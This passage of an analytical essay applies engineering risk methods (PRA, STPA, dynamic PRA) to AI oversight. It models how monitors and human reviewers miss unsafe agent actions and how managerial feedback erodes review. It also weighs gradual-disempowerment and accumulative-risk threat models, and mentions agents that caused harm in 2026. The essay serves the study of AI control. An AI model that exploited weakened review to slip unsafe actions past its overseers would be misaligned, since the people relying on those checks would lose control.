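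Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer whose group modeled NASA's safety organization, thinks the problem goes deeper than missing arrows. In 2004 she proposed STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats an accident as a failure of control. On this view, a system is safe when people and machines at every level enforce the limits on what the level below may do. Each person or machine needs an accurate picture of what it controls and feedback to keep that picture up to date.

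Leveson makes two main arguments against PRA. The first is that accidents can happen when nothing has broken. NASA's Mars Polar Lander was probably lost in 1999 because its software mistook vibration from the unfolding legs for a landing and shut down the engines above the surface. The sensors and software worked as specified, so a list of component failures would not have included this accident. The second argument is that barriers often fail for a shared reason that the tree leaves out. When a gas leak killed thousands of people at the Bhopal chemical plant in India in 1984, the refrigeration unit, the flare tower and other protections were all out of action or inadequate. An analyst who multiplied their separate failure probabilities would have calculated a tiny chance of them failing together, but cost cutting was weakening all of them.

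STPA, the method of analysis based on STAMP, starts from each control action and asks how it could be unsafe. An approval can be unsafe in four ways:

- The reviewer approves a harmful deletion.
- The reviewer holds back an urgent security fix.
- The reviewer approves a payment too late, after the account details have changed.
- The reviewer's standing permission remains in force after the task has ended.

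The miss probability q covers only the first. The analyst then looks for causes, such as a reviewer whose understanding of the agent predates its last update, or a manager who sees the number of approvals but not the number of errors caught. The result is a set of requirements, which might include a rule that nobody may raise the target for AI output without also raising the hours for review. That rule would have addressed the problem at the software company that counted only merged changes.

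*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) assigns traditional techniques to risks that follow a straight causal path and STPA to those with feedback loops and cascades. That seems reasonable, but STPA produces a long list of unsafe actions and requirements without probabilities, so it can't show anyone allocating a budget whether ten more hours of review would do more good than a better monitor.

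Nuclear risk analysis has its own method for handling feedback, dynamic PRA. Instead of drawing a fixed tree, the analyst simulates the plant through time, so the state of the system at one moment affects the next. Whenever equipment may fail or an operator may act, the simulation branches or draws a random outcome, with probabilities that depend on what has happened so far. The share of runs that end in damage gives the risk.

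Suppose 20 unsafe proposals reach the monitor each year, the monitor misses 10 percent of them, and the reviewer misses 10 percent of those that get past it. After each year in which no unsafe action goes uncaught, managers exempt another 10 percent of actions from review. If one does, they restore full review. The table gives long-run averages, and the second column of figures is for a monitor that misses half as many.

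| | Monitor misses 10% | Monitor misses 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Uncaught actions a year, fixed tree with full review | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Uncaught actions a year, managers react | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Average share of actions exempt from review | 14% | 21% |

The fixed tree predicts that the better monitor will halve the risk. With the feedback included, the risk falls by only about a third, because managers tend to exempt more actions when there are fewer incidents.

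This result depends on an invented rule for how managers react. Jackson and colleagues say it is technically feasible to build such responses into AI risk models, but warn that this substantially increases the number of parameters and the uncertainty. Their alternatives are to update static models often or to simulate the individual actors. Workshop participants doubted that the field has the resources to keep up either way. For an approval step, the loop is probably worth including, because an organization can look up what its managers did after the last few incidents. A loop that involves competitors or regulators would be much harder to estimate.

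### Harm without an accident

PRA needs an event that starts the accident and a state in which it ends. Kulveit and colleagues describe a kind of harm they call gradual disempowerment, which might have neither.

Their argument begins with why economies, governments and cultures serve people at all. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. More importantly, these institutions need human work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of national output goes to workers. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has more reason to educate and listen to them than one that lives on oil exports. If AI systems came to do most of the work, this dependence would weaken, even if no AI system sought power and each one did what its operator asked.

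Kulveit and colleagues add that efforts to repair one institution can overload another. A government could tax AI profits and support people who lost their jobs, but those people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Rules requiring human oversight would help for a time. But the more profit such rules cost, the stronger the incentive to get around them, and countries without them might become the richest.

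Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a related process, accumulative risk, in which smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, security breaches, mass surveillance and unemployment, interact and weaken society's ability to recover, until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. This process still has a trigger, so it fits a load–capacity model, with society's resilience as the pipe wall and the shock as a pressure surge. An analyst could in principle put the shock at the start of an event tree and let the later barriers weaken with time.

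The idea of a decaying barrier captures one part of both accounts, the falling power to correct errors. Suppose AI-run public services introduce ten harmful changes a year, and each year people find and reverse a share p of all those outstanding. The number outstanding settles at 10/p, which is about 11 when p is 0.9, 20 when p is 0.5, and 100 when p is 0.1. As p falls, far more harmful changes are in force at any time, even though the AI systems make no more errors than before and no accident happens. This is because each change lasts longer before it is reversed, which in nuclear terms is a longer exposure time.

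Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as an existential outcome only if people permanently lose their influence and have no realistic way of restoring it. In the calculation, that corresponds to p falling to zero and staying there. Evidence that p is falling, such as the loss of staff who could run a service without AI, does not establish that it will reach zero.

Three things remain outside the model, one of which is the initiating event. A failure on demand occurs when an event calls on a barrier and the barrier doesn't work, but in gradual disempowerment no particular moment calls on the barrier. Chin writes the scenario in the standard form, with general-purpose AI as the hazard, "AI displaces human labour" as the event and loss of autonomy as the consequence. But the displacement would take years, and no one could count how often it occurs per year. His historical parallel is the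 stock market crash of May 2010, when automated trading helped erase almost a trillion dollars of value within half an hour before prices recovered. Traders had adopted the technology over years, but the crash was sudden, so it resembles Kasirzadeh's account more than gradual disempowerment.

The end state is also undefined, whereas core damage has a technical definition that engineers can check. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may remain wealthy but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. They suggest measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of legislation. They do not settle when a change in these measures becomes critical, and Kasirzadeh sets aside the same problem for accumulative risk. Without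 a threshold, an analyst can report a trend but not the frequency of an outcome.

The hardest thing the aging model leaves out is that people's preferences can change. In a seeded test, the organization knows which actions the reviewer should have stopped, but nobody has those answers for a whole society. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to supply much of people's news, advice and companionship, which could alter their preferences. If people then approve of an arrangement that their predecessors would have rejected, the oversight barrier may have failed, or people may simply have changed their minds. Estimating a failure probability can't settle which, because the disagreement is about what should count as failure.

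### Whether people would push back

Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that these gradual scenarios leave out resistance. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes matters worse and depict a society that slides toward catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost work or autonomy to it. His precedents are the Luddites, who broke textile machines in England in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to limit the use of AI. He also thinks a single worldwide decline is unlikely because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI and employment differently.

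In the aging model's terms, Jedlička points to maintenance that the gradual scenarios omit. His point has some merit, because AI companies paused work in 2026 after their agents caused harm, which shows that incidents can restore some oversight. Those pauses followed visible accidents, which gradual disempowerment might not produce, but mass layoffs would also be visible and could provoke a response without an accident.

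Jedlička's criticism is less damaging to Kulveit and colleagues' argument than he suggests. They do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they answer that economic pressure would also influence the governments and cultures that might resist. They also believe intervention is still possible. Jedlička offers his historical cases as illustrations of recurring patterns and acknowledges that the direct effect of machine breaking was often short-lived, so the cases don't show that resistance would succeed. He concludes that the range of possible futures is wider than the gradual scenarios allow, and that the expectation of powerful AI could cause sudden social disruption before the technology arrives.

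Past data can't resolve this dispute. Jackson and colleagues note that loss of control over AI has no historical analogues, which makes it hard to list the scenarios, let alone assign them frequencies. They suspect that many current AI risk models capture only part of the danger and therefore work best as lower limits. This is especially true of an event tree for approval steps, which would show no increase in risk if people stopped a smaller share of unsafe actions because they no longer considered them unsafe.
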